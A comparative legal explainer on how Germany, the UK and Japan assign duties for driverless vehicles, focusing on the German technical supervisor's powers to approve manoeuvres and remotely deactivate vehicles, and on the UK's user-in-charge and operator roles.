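# Technical supervisors and remote deactivation duties for driverless vehicles in Germany, the UK and Japan

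## Why driverless vehicles still have a responsible human

A driverless vehicle steers, brakes and finds its way through traffic with nobody at the controls. Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan have each passed a law allowing such vehicles on public roads, and under all three laws a person or company still has duties while the vehicle drives itself. In Germany, a person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function remotely. The UK plans to license companies to deal with problems during driverless journeys. Japan gives permits to operators, who must post a supervisor at a monitoring centre or in the vehicle.

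These people, who are not drivers in the ordinary sense, are needed partly because the vehicles have limits, but mostly because drivers have many legal duties besides steering that someone must still perform.

### Levels 3 and 4

Engineers and legislators classify automated vehicles using SAE International's scale from Level 0 to Level 5. The important distinction here is between Level 3 and Level 4. Atlas Magazine's *Self-driving* (2022) explains that at Level 3 the driver may let go of the wheel but must be ready to take over as soon as the system prompts them. A Level 4 vehicle does not depend on anyone taking over. It drives itself within set limits, such as a particular district or route, and must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches them. German law calls this the minimal-risk state, in which the vehicle is at a standstill in the safest place available with its hazard lights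 on.

The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), covers only Level 4 vehicles. The government said it was not legislating for Level 5 vehicles, which would cope with every road and condition a human driver can. The law therefore assumes that a vehicle will sometimes stop and be unable to continue on its own, possibly with passengers inside and traffic queuing behind it.

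### What a driver does besides steering

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention, sets out many of a driver's duties. Drivers and other road users must obey signs, traffic lights, road markings and police officers directing traffic. An officer's directions override the lights, so a driver waved through a red light must go. Drivers must also make way for an ambulance with its siren on. A driver who breaks down on a motorway must try to move the vehicle off the carriageway and, if that fails, warn approaching traffic.

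A crash brings more duties. Under Article 31 of the United Nations convention, a driver in an accident must stop as soon as that is possible without creating a new danger, and try to keep the site safe. If someone has died or suffered serious injury, the driver must also try to keep the traces undisturbed. Other people in the accident may ask the driver to identify himself or herself. If anyone is hurt, the driver must notify the police and normally wait for them. The duty to help the injured comes from national law, which the article leaves untouched. (Germany entered a reservation against the clause on notifying and waiting for the police, so its own law governs that point.)

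A vehicle cannot perform some of a driver's duties, such as putting an injured cyclist in the recovery position or telling a police officer what happened, even if its software can plausibly obey a traffic light and it can stop itself after a collision. National law adds smaller duties of this kind. The German bill's example is wearing a seat belt. The government saw no sign that a vehicle could make its passengers buckle up, so that duty stays with the passengers, and the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account) has to make arrangements for compliance.

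### The rule that every vehicle has a driver

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The drafters counted a person guiding a herd along a road as a driver, but they did not have self-driving vehicles in mind.

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which works on the road traffic treaties within the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addressed the problem in September 2018 by adopting UNECE's *Resolution on the deployment of highly and fully automated vehicles* (2018). The resolution offers guidance to parties to the Vienna Convention and its predecessor, the Geneva Convention of 1949. It is not binding, as the British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) notes. UN News' *UN resolution paves way for mass use of driverless cars* (2018) lists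 traffic rules, insurance and data protection among the questions still open.

The German government nonetheless relied heavily on the 2018 resolution. The Deutscher Bundestag paper starts from the ordinary car, where the driver guarantees that somebody can stop the vehicle if need be. Removing the driver removes that guarantee. The government read the Convention, together with the resolution, as permitting driverless vehicles so long as a person can deactivate the system, whether from inside the vehicle or from any distance outside it. It introduced the technical supervisor expressly to make the law compatible with existing international rules. It required the supervisor to be a natural person because it feared that an institution's internal organisation could interfere with the job. A later presentation by the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German Framework for Autonomous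 Driving* (2024), gives the same account of the role's origin.

That argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because the Convention has changed. The new Article 34bis, whose text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), treats a vehicle as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system, on two conditions:

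- The system complies with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their equipment.
- The system complies with domestic legislation governing operation.

*Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, gives 14 July 2022 as the date of entry into force, almost a year after the German Act took effect. Article 34bis does not mention deactivation or a person who must be able to do it. Under its wording, a country could now satisfy the driver rule without a human being able to switch the vehicle off, provided its own law allowed that. Germany's requirement for a technical supervisor is based more on German law and the non-binding resolution than on Article 34bis.

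Article 34bis settles only whether a vehicle has a driver. An automated driving system, by definition, exercises "dynamic control": it steers and sets the speed, monitors the road, responds to events in traffic, and plans and signals manoeuvres. Dynamic control does not include a driver's other duties, such as exchanging names after a collision. Each country decides who performs those duties, and the Department for Transport described this as the point of the approach, because states can make sure that the duties are still fulfilled in a way that suits their own law. Each country's rules also apply only within its borders, so a vehicle that counts as having a driver under German rules does not have that status in France by virtue of those rules.

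### Which convention binds which country

Germany ratified the Vienna Convention in 1978 and the UK did so in 2018, according to the register of parties to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968). Japan is not a party to it, but acceded to the Geneva Convention in 1964, according to the register for the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949). The UK belongs to both treaties. Between states that belong to both, the Vienna Convention replaces the Geneva Convention.

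Article 34bis applies to Germany and the UK but not to Japan. The Geneva Convention also requires a driver, and in 2021 the Department for Transport saw no pressure among the convention's parties to change it. The UK held that both conventions had always been flexible enough to allow automated vehicles and that Article 34bis merely made this clear. Japan needs no amendment if that is right, but it can rely only on the 2018 resolution if the stricter German reading is correct. Japanese lawyers do not seem to have worried much about this. They have paid little attention to who the driver is, and more to which uses the law should permit, such as lorry platoons on motorways and privately owned cars.

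In June 2026 another UNECE body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with support from the European Union, the UK and Japan (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, monitor performance after the vehicles go into service, and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. The forum also amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they still work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. These rules relate to the technical condition in Article 34bis. Each country still has to write its own legislation on operation, which creates the supervisor and operator roles.

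### The three laws

Germany was the first of the three countries to legislate for driverless vehicles. In 2017 it had amended its Road Traffic Act to let a driver hand control to the vehicle, which covers Level 3 automation. The Act that allowed vehicles to run without a driver entered into force on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany*, and an ordinance with the technical and operating details followed on 1 July 2022. A driverless vehicle may run only in a defined operating area, meaning public roads that a German authority has approved for it. EU vehicle law at the time assumed a driver throughout, including in its rules on the driver's seat and field of vision, and the German government argued that waiting for the EU would endanger the country's lead in the technology.

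In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May 2024, sorts vehicles by whether someone on board must be ready to drive. If so, that person is the user-in-charge, who is not driving while the automated feature is on but must take control when the vehicle issues a transition demand. If not, a licensed company, the no-user-in-charge operator, is responsible for the journey. Another company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the main licensing rules have not yet been made.

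Japan amended its Road Traffic Act on 27 April 2022, effective 1 April 2023. The amendment created a legal category called specified automated operation, which covers running a Level 4 vehicle without a driver and requires a permit. The permit holder must appoint a specified automated operation supervisor to watch the operation and respond to accidents, and must also have people who can act at the scene.

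### Watching, approving, stopping and driving

"Remote operator" can refer to a person outside the vehicle doing any of four tasks, which the laws treat very differently.

Watching means following the vehicle on a screen, through its cameras or status signals. This is the core of the Japanese supervisor's job. The German supervisor does not have to watch constantly and only needs to be ready when the vehicle sends a request. In the UK, a vehicle travels "autonomously" under the UK Parliament Act only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. The operator can still watch for problems such as a breakdown or a sick passenger, since it has general responsibility for detecting and responding to them.

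Approving a manoeuvre means permitting the vehicle to carry it out itself, using its own sensors. For example, if a traffic light fails and stays red, the vehicle waits because driving on would break the rules, and the German supervisor can approve its going through. If the supervisor takes a minute to decide, the vehicle stands still, which is annoying for the passengers but not dangerous in the way a minute's delay in braking would be.

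Under the German scheme, the technical supervisor stops a vehicle indirectly, by deactivating its autonomous driving function. The vehicle must then bring itself to the minimal-risk state. The German government's reading of the Vienna Convention depends on the supervisor's power to deactivate this function.

Remote driving is steering and braking from outside the vehicle in real time. A poor connection matters a great deal here because the person is doing the driving that the vehicle would otherwise do. Remote driving also occupies one person per vehicle, whereas a supervisor can approve manoeuvres for several vehicles in turn. Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport lists "no remote driving" among the starting points of the 2021 Act. The UN road safety forum also treated the subject separately. An extract from UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2018)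 and the related discussions shows that a separate paper on drivers who operate a vehicle from outside was still in preparation when the forum adopted its resolution on automated vehicles. The British definition of a no-user-in-charge journey is broader. It includes journeys on which, at any point, no individual in the vehicle is controlling it, which seems to cover a stretch driven remotely, so long as the vehicle has an authorised no-user-in-charge feature.

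The roles line up only roughly across the three countries:

| Role | Germany | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the driverless vehicle or service | Keeper | No-user-in-charge operator | Permitted operator |
| Supervises the vehicle | Technical supervisor, who must be a natural person | No individual supervisor in the Act; the operator has the responsibility | Specified automated operation supervisor |
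| Sits in the vehicle ready to take over, where the system needs it | Driver | User-in-charge | Driver |
| Vouches for how the vehicle drives itself | Manufacturer, through a binding declaration | Authorised self-driving entity | No separate role in the permit system |

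## How a German technical supervisor deactivates a vehicle and approves manoeuvres

Sections 1d to 1f of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) give the German technical supervisor two powers, approving manoeuvres and deactivating the vehicle, and attach duties to them. The Bundesministerium der Justiz (justice ministry) provides the current wording in its consolidated text of the Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). An ordinance, the ministry's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), covers the details of daily operation.

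### Before the vehicle sets off

The keeper picks the roads the vehicle will run on and asks the authority to approve them as its defined operating area. Under the ordinance, the application must include proof that deactivation and manoeuvre approval will be possible there at all times. The keeper must also provide rooms and computer systems fit for the supervisor's job. Every day before service starts, the keeper must have the vehicle taken on a test drive to activate its systems, then have its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors checked.

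Once in service, the vehicle must drive itself without a driver stepping in and without permanent monitoring by the supervisor. In the explanatory memorandum to its bill, which the Bundestag printed in March 2021, the government wrote that the vehicle must cope with the route, the weather and the hours of operation without outside help. It must also handle sudden problems in traffic, such as a car ahead braking hard, without the supervisor's involvement.

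Manoeuvre approval is for situations that nobody could plan for when the authority approved the route, so a keeper cannot rely on the supervisor to make up for a vehicle's known weaknesses. If a vehicle cannot comply with the traffic rules at a particular spot, the government's solution was to exclude that spot from the operating area. It thought this might rule out level crossings without barriers, or stretches with adjoining farm and forest tracks.

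### When going on would break a traffic rule

Human drivers bend traffic rules now and then to get round an obstruction. A driverless vehicle may not do so on its own initiative. If it could continue only by breaking a rule, sections 1e and 1f of the Act lead to this sequence:

1. The vehicle puts itself into the minimal-risk state.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres for continuing the journey and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
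3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to approve it.
4. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

In the third step, section 1f(2) obliges the supervisor to approve the manoeuvre as soon as three conditions hold: the vehicle has indicated the manoeuvre, its data are good enough to judge the situation, and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. If the cameras show only the back of a lorry, the second condition fails and the supervisor does not have to approve. The Act does not list the data that the vehicle must send or set a number of seconds for the decision. It requires only that the vehicle give notice in good time.

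The approval's effect on the traffic rule is less clear. The government described the task as approving, in a particular situation, a manoeuvre that the general rules would forbid, such as using the opposite side of the road to pass a crashed vehicle. But sections 1d to 1f contain no clause that suspends those rules. The government seems to have reasoned that drivers already solve such situations by showing consideration for one another, so there is no real breach. It cited section 6 of the Road Traffic Regulations, which requires a driver passing an obstacle to give way to oncoming traffic, but that duty does not obviously permit the driver to cross a solid line.

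### When the supervisor sets the manoeuvre

Sometimes the vehicle cannot propose a manoeuvre. Section 1e(3) relaxes the technical requirements for "other impairments" that leave the vehicle unable to handle the driving task alone. The vehicle still meets the requirements if it can ask the supervisor for a manoeuvre in good time, the supervisor can set one, and the vehicle can then carry it out by itself. A manufacturer therefore does not need software that can work out a manoeuvre for every situation.

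The supervisor checks any manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, but can also set one, which the vehicle then checks. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and enter the minimal-risk state. The Act does not let the supervisor override the refusal. This is sensible because the supervisor sees only what the cameras transmit, perhaps with a delay, while the vehicle measures its surroundings directly. But a false alarm can keep the vehicle standing. If its software classifies a plastic bag as a child, the supervisor may be unable to make the vehicle move despite seeing the mistake.

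The refusal rule in section 1e(2) no. 5 mentions only manoeuvres that the supervisor has set. When the vehicle carries out its own proposal, there is still a safeguard, because every driverless vehicle must also have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority throughout the journey.

The supervisor's duties leave a larger gap. Section 1f(2) obliges the supervisor to assess and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle indicates, but in a section 1e(3) case the vehicle may indicate only that it needs one. On a literal reading, the supervisor then has no duty to devise a manoeuvre. In practice, the separate duty to secure traffic after a stop will often have much the same effect, since the best way to secure traffic may be to move the vehicle out of the way.

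The government did not fully separate the two procedures. In explaining section 1e(3), it wrote that the vehicle proposes manoeuvres and that the supervisor should also be able to set them where possible. It expected the vehicle to be at a secure standstill already. In one of its examples, instead of stopping on the hard shoulder, the vehicle drives slowly to the next lay-by, where the passengers can get out. The supervisor decides whether the manoeuvre is permissible, because the vehicle cannot, and the vehicle then carries it out.

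### A lorry blocking the lane

The government's main example was a two-lane road with a solid line or an overtaking ban, and a stationary obstacle in one lane. Suppose the obstacle is a broken-down lorry and a driverless shuttle with four passengers comes up behind it. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and pedestrians, then cross the line to pass the lorry.

The shuttle instead stops in the safest place it can reach and switches on its hazard lights. It is now in the minimal-risk state, so the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay. The shuttle proposes to cross the line at low speed and return to its lane beyond the lorry. It sends data with the proposal, possibly camera images and the positions of nearby objects.

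The supervisor has to find out whether the lorry has broken down or is only waiting in a queue, whether it is hiding oncoming traffic, and whether its driver is about to climb out of the cab. If the supervisor can answer these questions from the data and the way is safe, they must approve the manoeuvre. The shuttle then pulls out under its own control. If a cyclist comes round the bend halfway through, the shuttle has to react as it would in ordinary driving, and the supervisor is not expected to intervene remotely.

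Suppose the lorry stands at an angle and the shuttle's software finds no route to propose. The shuttle requests a manoeuvre, and the supervisor specifies one that takes it wide of the lorry's rear corner. If the shuttle's sensors detect a mechanic crouching there, whom the supervisor could not see, the shuttle must not carry out the manoeuvre and must stay in the minimal-risk state. The supervisor can wait for the mechanic to move or try another manoeuvre.

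The government discussed its example under section 1e(3). On the wording of the Act, however, the first version of the example belongs under section 1e(2), because only a traffic rule is holding the shuttle back. The classification makes little difference if the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre. If it proposes none, the supervisor has to devise one, and the refusal rule clearly applies.

The government expected vehicles to need this kind of help mainly in the early years, because it thought the technology would not yet be able to assess every situation and cooperate with other drivers well enough to get past an obstacle alone.

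### Deactivating the vehicle

The supervisor and anyone travelling in the vehicle can deactivate it at any time. The government's draft did not give passengers this power. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the transport committee added it after discussions with consumer advocates. The committee described it as an emergency stop and expected it to make passengers feel safer.

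A deactivated vehicle must bring itself to the minimal-risk state, so part of its automation has to keep working after deactivation. The government wanted the vehicle to stop at the next opportunity and to take the seriousness of the fault into account, rather than make an emergency stop every time. A supervisor who deactivates a vehicle because it is driving badly therefore still depends on its automation to stop it properly.

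Most stops do not require the supervisor to do anything first, as this list of the events in section 1e(2) shows:

| Event | Who or what starts the stop |
|---|---|
| The vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule | The vehicle |
| The supervisor sets a manoeuvre that would endanger people | The vehicle |
| The vehicle reaches its technical limits or the edge of its operating area | The vehicle |
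| A technical fault impairs the autonomous driving function | The vehicle |
| The radio link breaks off, or an intruder gains access to it | The vehicle |
| The vehicle signals that it needs deactivation | The supervisor, who must act without delay |
| A passenger or the supervisor chooses to deactivate the vehicle | That person |

The duty to deactivate the vehicle on a signal probably applies in few cases, although it looks central. A vehicle that detects a serious fault has to stop anyway, and the Act gives no example of a vehicle that would call for deactivation while still driving.

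Another duty leaves more to the supervisor's judgement. The vehicle must immediately report any impairment of its functions, and the supervisor must assess these status signals and take measures to secure traffic if necessary. For example, if a shuttle reports a dirty camera but can still drive with its remaining sensors, the supervisor has to consider whether it should carry on, even if the shuttle has not signalled that it should be deactivated. Deactivation is one of the measures available.

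After any stop, whether the supervisor or the vehicle started it, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take the measures needed to secure traffic. The government explained that the supervisor should tell passengers what has happened and what they should or can do. The supervisor must also make sure the vehicle does not obstruct traffic and, where necessary, make an emergency call and speak to other road users or the emergency services.

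### When the radio link fails

A supervisor needs a connection to the vehicle to approve a manoeuvre or deactivate it. The vehicle must therefore maintain a stable, secure link, and put itself into the minimal-risk state if the link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it. The government explained that its draft required redundancy, so that one connection remains when another fails. On that reading, losing a single mobile network need not stop the vehicle.

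In comments that the Deutscher Bundestag published in April 2021, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, pointed out gaps in coverage, for instance in tunnels, and asked for clearer requirements for operating areas. It also asked what would happen if a communications failure cut off the supervisor, and whether a supervisor could cope with many emergencies at once, as in a storm or a mass pile-up.

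The ordinance partly addresses this by requiring the keeper to prove that deactivation is possible throughout the operating area at all times. An operating area that includes a tunnel without reception should fail that test. An unexpected outage is harder to plan for. The automatic stop protects against a vehicle driving on without supervision, but one network failure could stop many vehicles at once while their supervisors cannot reach them. The supervisors would still have a duty to contact passengers and would need another way to do so.

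If the manufacturer discovers that somebody has tampered with the vehicle or its radio links, it must immediately tell the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which approves vehicles, and the authority responsible for the operating area. It must also take the necessary countermeasures.

### What ends a stop

When a vehicle has stopped in the minimal-risk state, section 14(3) of the ordinance requires the supervisor to investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and to record the result, before ending the stop. Until then, the vehicle may not drive off, even if the obstacle has cleared.

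The provision makes no exception for trivial causes. In the lorry example, the shuttle entered the minimal-risk state because of a solid line, so on a literal reading the supervisor has to carry out and document an investigation before the shuttle may pass. The investigation may be quick if the camera images clearly show the cause. Even so, a simple approval involves talking to passengers, assessing the manoeuvre, investigating the cause and making a written record.

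The rule is stricter when a defect in the vehicle caused the stop. The supervisor must then take over the driving manually until somebody has made a lasting repair. Restarting the software is not enough. The ordinance assigns this task to the supervisor personally, but the supervisor may use other suitable people with the keeper's consent, and they may drive the vehicle manually if they hold the right licence. Since the supervisor may be in a control centre many kilometres away, someone will usually have to travel to the vehicle. The keeper of a driverless service therefore still needs people who can drive and can reach the operating area.

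A network outage is not a defect in the vehicle, so section 14(3) does not prevent the vehicle from driving itself again once the link is back and the supervisor has completed the investigation. But if the vehicle's own antenna has failed, somebody has to drive the vehicle manually until the antenna is repaired.

If a stationary vehicle endangers the safety and flow of traffic, section 14(3) requires its immediate removal from the road, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data. This exception could be broad, because a vehicle standing in a traffic lane on a busy street will very often obstruct traffic, and the ordinance does not explain how much obstruction is enough to require removal.

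### Danger that the vehicle does not signal

The Act's procedures depend heavily on the vehicle detecting its own problems, so they are harder to apply when a vehicle misreads its surroundings and sends no signal. Suppose a supervisor is dealing with a request from one shuttle and notices, on the screen for another, that it is heading for a flooded underpass because its software has classified the water as wet road. The supervisor has the power to deactivate the second shuttle, but it is uncertain whether they also have a duty to do so.

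The wording of Section 1f(2) no. 2 suggests that the technical supervisor need not monitor the vehicle constantly. It requires deactivation without delay once the vehicle system indicates the need for it, and mentions no other trigger. In its memorandum in the Deutscher Bundestag paper, the government called the role an *Evidenzkontrolle*, roughly a check on what is evident, as opposed to constant monitoring, and wrote that the equipment must alert the supervisor when action is necessary.

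Comparing the supervisor's duties with those of a Level 3 driver strengthens this reading. Under section 1b of the Act, the driver must take back control when the system asks. The driver must also do so on recognising that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, or when obvious circumstances ought to make the driver recognise it. Parliament adopted that second duty in 2017 but included nothing like it when it wrote the supervisor's duties in 2021. The omission looks deliberate and has a practical reason, because a duty to react to everything on the screen comes close to a duty to watch the screen, which the Act was meant to make unnecessary.

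The argument for a duty to deactivate the vehicle is based on the purpose of the supervisor's role, which was to guarantee that somebody can stop the vehicle when there is no ordinary driver to do so. That guarantee gives little protection if the supervisor is allowed to watch the shuttle drive into the water without stopping it.

Others involved in the legislation also described the job more broadly than the government did. The Bundesrat called the supervisor a control authority for the vehicle's electronics. In its view, the duties of an ordinary driver, a Level 3 driver and a technical supervisor differed considerably, but only in extent. The Green group in the Bundestag described a supervisor who monitors the driving and can intervene, in a motion that the committee rejected. None of these remarks was about dangers the vehicle does not signal, so they are weak evidence of what the law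 requires.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates a duty to look from a duty to act on what one has seen. The Act and the memorandum rule out a general duty to look, but they do not clearly settle what a supervisor who has already seen the water must do. The reasons for not requiring constant monitoring do not apply to that supervisor, who needs only to press a button. The comparison with Level 3 drivers is also weaker here. It makes sense not to blame a supervisor for missing something on an unwatched screen, but less sense to excuse one who noticed it.

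Supervisors also have duties outside section 1f(2). The Bundesrat assumed that general fault liability under the Civil Code would continue to apply alongside the Road Traffic Act. A supervisor who knowingly ignores an obvious and serious danger would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk, even if he or she complies with the literal wording of section 1f(2).

A supervisor who has only a vague doubt, such as from glimpsing something odd on a grainy image, may have good reason not to deactivate the vehicle. Stopping is not always the safe choice because, as the Bundesrat pointed out in a different context, a stationary vehicle can itself be an obstacle and a danger. If the law punished every failure to deactivate, supervisors would stop vehicles too often, and some of those stops would cause accidents.

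A telephone call from the police falls between a signal from the vehicle system and a danger the supervisor has to look for. So does a call from a passenger, although a passenger can usually deactivate the vehicle directly. A driverless delivery van has nobody on board, so the supervisor may be the only person able to stop it. Parliament could clarify the duty by adding one sentence, for example that a supervisor must deactivate the vehicle on becoming aware of an immediate danger. This would not require supervisors to monitor vehicles constantly.

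### How parliament changed the draft in 2021

The most important change to the supervisor's duties concerned manoeuvre approval. Under the government's draft, the supervisor had to approve a manoeuvre once the vehicle had indicated it and the data allowed an assessment of the situation. The draft had no provision for a negative assessment. The Bundesrat objected that this could be misread as an obligation to approve some kind of movement. A vehicle might have stopped to avoid an accident, and leaving it there might be the only way to prevent a collision.

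The Bundestag committee answered the main objection by rewriting the duty. The supervisor now has to assess the manoeuvre expressly, and is required to approve it only if it does not endanger road safety. The Bundesrat had also argued that leaving the vehicle where it is should count as a decision requiring the supervisor's approval, since a stationary vehicle can endanger traffic. The committee did not add this to the duty, although the supervisor's obligation to secure traffic after a stop partly addresses that danger.

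The committee also tightened the definition of the minimal-risk state. The draft defined it as a state offering the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties. It required a standstill in a safe place with hazard lights on only in the provision on technical limits, faults and the edge of the operating area. The committee moved these requirements into the definition, so that they apply to every such stop, including one after deactivation or a lost radio link. It also added the vehicle's occupants to the people whom the stop must protect, since the draft definition had omitted them even though the law is largely about passenger shuttles.

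A smaller change affected the keeper. The draft required the keeper to perform the supervisor's tasks, though the memorandum explained that the keeper could entrust them to somebody else. The final version requires the keeper to ensure that the tasks are done. This suits the committee's expectation that keepers would hire a commercial service provider with several employees.

The final Act omits one of the Bundesrat's proposals, an express requirement that vehicles obey police officers' signals and clear the road for emergency vehicles with blue lights and sirens. It requires only general compliance with the traffic rules that apply to driving. These rules include both duties, so the difference is mainly one of emphasis.

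The committee recommended the amended bill on 19 May 2021. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD groups and the opposition FDP voted in favour, the AfD and the Left voted against, and the Greens abstained. Much of the criticism concerned liability, data protection and vehicle certification. The FDP welcomed the bill but wanted workable requirements for technical supervisors, including how many vehicles one supervisor could oversee. The bill left that number to a later ordinance.

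### The Act of 12 May 2026

The Road Traffic Act and the ordinance were both last amended by an Act of 12 May 2026, which left the supervisor's role intact. In the current Bundesministerium der Justiz text, the four duties in section 1f(2) have the same wording as in 2021, including the duty to deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need. It is therefore still unclear whether the supervisor must respond to a danger that the vehicle has not signalled.

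The 2021 version of the Act required a driverless vehicle to have an operating permit from the KBA. The current Act also accepts EU type approval under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, or a comparable approval under other rules that apply in Germany. A manufacturer with EU type approval for a model therefore does not need a separate German permit under this provision.

A vehicle with EU approval still needs a technical supervisor and an approved operating area in Germany. It must also have the equipment listed in section 1e(2), including equipment that lets it propose manoeuvres, be deactivated and stop when the radio link fails.

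The ordinance does not yet seem to fully reflect the Act on this point. In the current Bundesministerium der Justiz text, the provisions on operating areas and registration still require a KBA operating permit or an approval from another European state that the KBA has recognised as equivalent. An authority would presumably follow the Act, which ranks above the ordinance, but a keeper with an EU-approved vehicle might reasonably want that confirmed before buying a fleet.

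### Remote driving under the 2025 ordinance

The 2021 Act left out remote driving, which Germany now regulates separately under the Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation (StVFernLV). The regulation came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial period. Benjamin von Bodungen, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, analyses it in *Teleoperated driving*.

A remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver while controlling it and takes on a driver's duties in general. A technical supervisor does not become the driver merely by approving a manoeuvre or deactivating a vehicle, and has the duties listed in section 1f(2). The problem of unsignalled danger hardly arises for a remote driver, who has to watch the road and brake for a flooded underpass whether or not a warning appears on the screen.

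Treating the remote driver as an ordinary driver also creates problems. A driver must put out a warning triangle at a sufficient distance after a breakdown, secure a loose load and wait at the scene of an accident. Someone in a control centre cannot do any of these things. Von Bodungen criticises the regulation for failing to adapt these duties to remote drivers.

The law on driverless vehicles handles the same problem better because it places the duty on someone who can organise the work. According to the government, the keeper must arrange for compliance with the rules on securing a broken-down vehicle and its load. The keeper can assign the job to the supervisor, a third party or even the passengers, though this does not guarantee that a warning triangle will be set up quickly.

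The keeper of a driverless vehicle can hire a service provider to supply technical supervisors, but a remote driver must be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, so a company cannot offer remote chauffeurs to private car owners. Remote drivers must also be at least 21, have held the relevant licence for at least three years and complete special training.

Because remote driving depends on the connection, the regulation requires low latency, high availability and low error rates. It also limits remotely driven vehicles to 80 km/h. If the connection breaks or the driving functions fail, the vehicle must put itself into the minimal-risk state, as a driverless vehicle must. It also needs emergency braking, a lane departure warning system and an emergency stop switch for the occupants.

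A keeper needs an operating licence from the KBA and approval of the operating area from the state authority. To bring back a defective shuttle by remote driving instead of sending somebody out, a company that already runs driverless shuttles would apparently need the separate approvals for remote driving, and the shuttle would have to meet the technical requirements of both schemes.

The legal basis of the remote driving rules is also in dispute. The ministry relied on a clause in the Road Traffic Act that allows temporary exceptions for experiments if the rules prevent risks to road safety. The Conference of Transport Ministers had said in October 2024 that this clause was unsuitable. Von Bodungen questions whether remote driving can meet the safety condition, given transmission delays and errors and the driver's physical and mental distance from the road. The ministry originally saw remote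 driving as a bridge to autonomous vehicles, but interest groups want it to become a permanent form of transport with a firmer place in the Act.

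## How UK law divides duties between a user-in-charge and an operator

The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the duties among the authorised self-driving entity, the no-user-in-charge operator and, on journeys that need one, a user-in-charge. It creates no equivalent of the single person outside the vehicle on whom German law relies.

The scheme covers England, Scotland and Wales. Most of it should come into force in late 2027, so no motorist in Britain yet has the immunity described below and no company holds an operator's licence. Only permits for passenger services are available now.

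### Authorising a vehicle

The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the self-driving test. The vehicle must be designed or adapted so that one of its features lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. An infraction is anything that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if a human had been in control. This excludes offences that depend on the driver's state of mind, because the Act assumes that nobody can prove what the hypothetical driver was thinking.

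A car may pass the test on motorways in dry weather but fail it on country lanes. The authorisation therefore has to specify, for each automated feature, where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes, how the feature switches on and off, and whether it works with or without a user-in-charge. One car can have both kinds of feature, such as one that drives it along the motorway with its owner at the wheel and another that parks it in a multi-storey car park with nobody inside. The authorisation must make it possible to tell which feature is engaged at any time, because different people have duties in each case.

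Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times, and a public register records who it is. This will presumably be the manufacturer or the software developer in most cases, though the Act does not require either. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If a software update makes a model brake late at zebra crossings, the entity must fix this, regardless of who is in the car.

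The entity must also be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, explains that the entity needs money to provide software and security updates throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator's demands, and pay any penalties. An overdraft facility or insurance might be enough, without cash reserves.

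### How safe is safe enough

The statement of safety principles is so far only a draft, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it before the first authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on ten principles on 17 June 2026. The closing date was 9 September, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Under the draft, vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and stay within the limits of their design.

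The Act requires principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the department's draft sets the standard at that minimum. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it unambitious for a machine. The department answered that nobody had defined a higher standard or worked out how to measure one. It also feared that going beyond the new UN regulation on automated driving would delay vehicles that could make the roads safer.

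It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The first British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and collision figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road. That is a good reason to have no number at first, but it will weaken as fleets grow. In the meantime, much depends on how examiners judge behaviour. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft on behalf of the intelligent transport industry.

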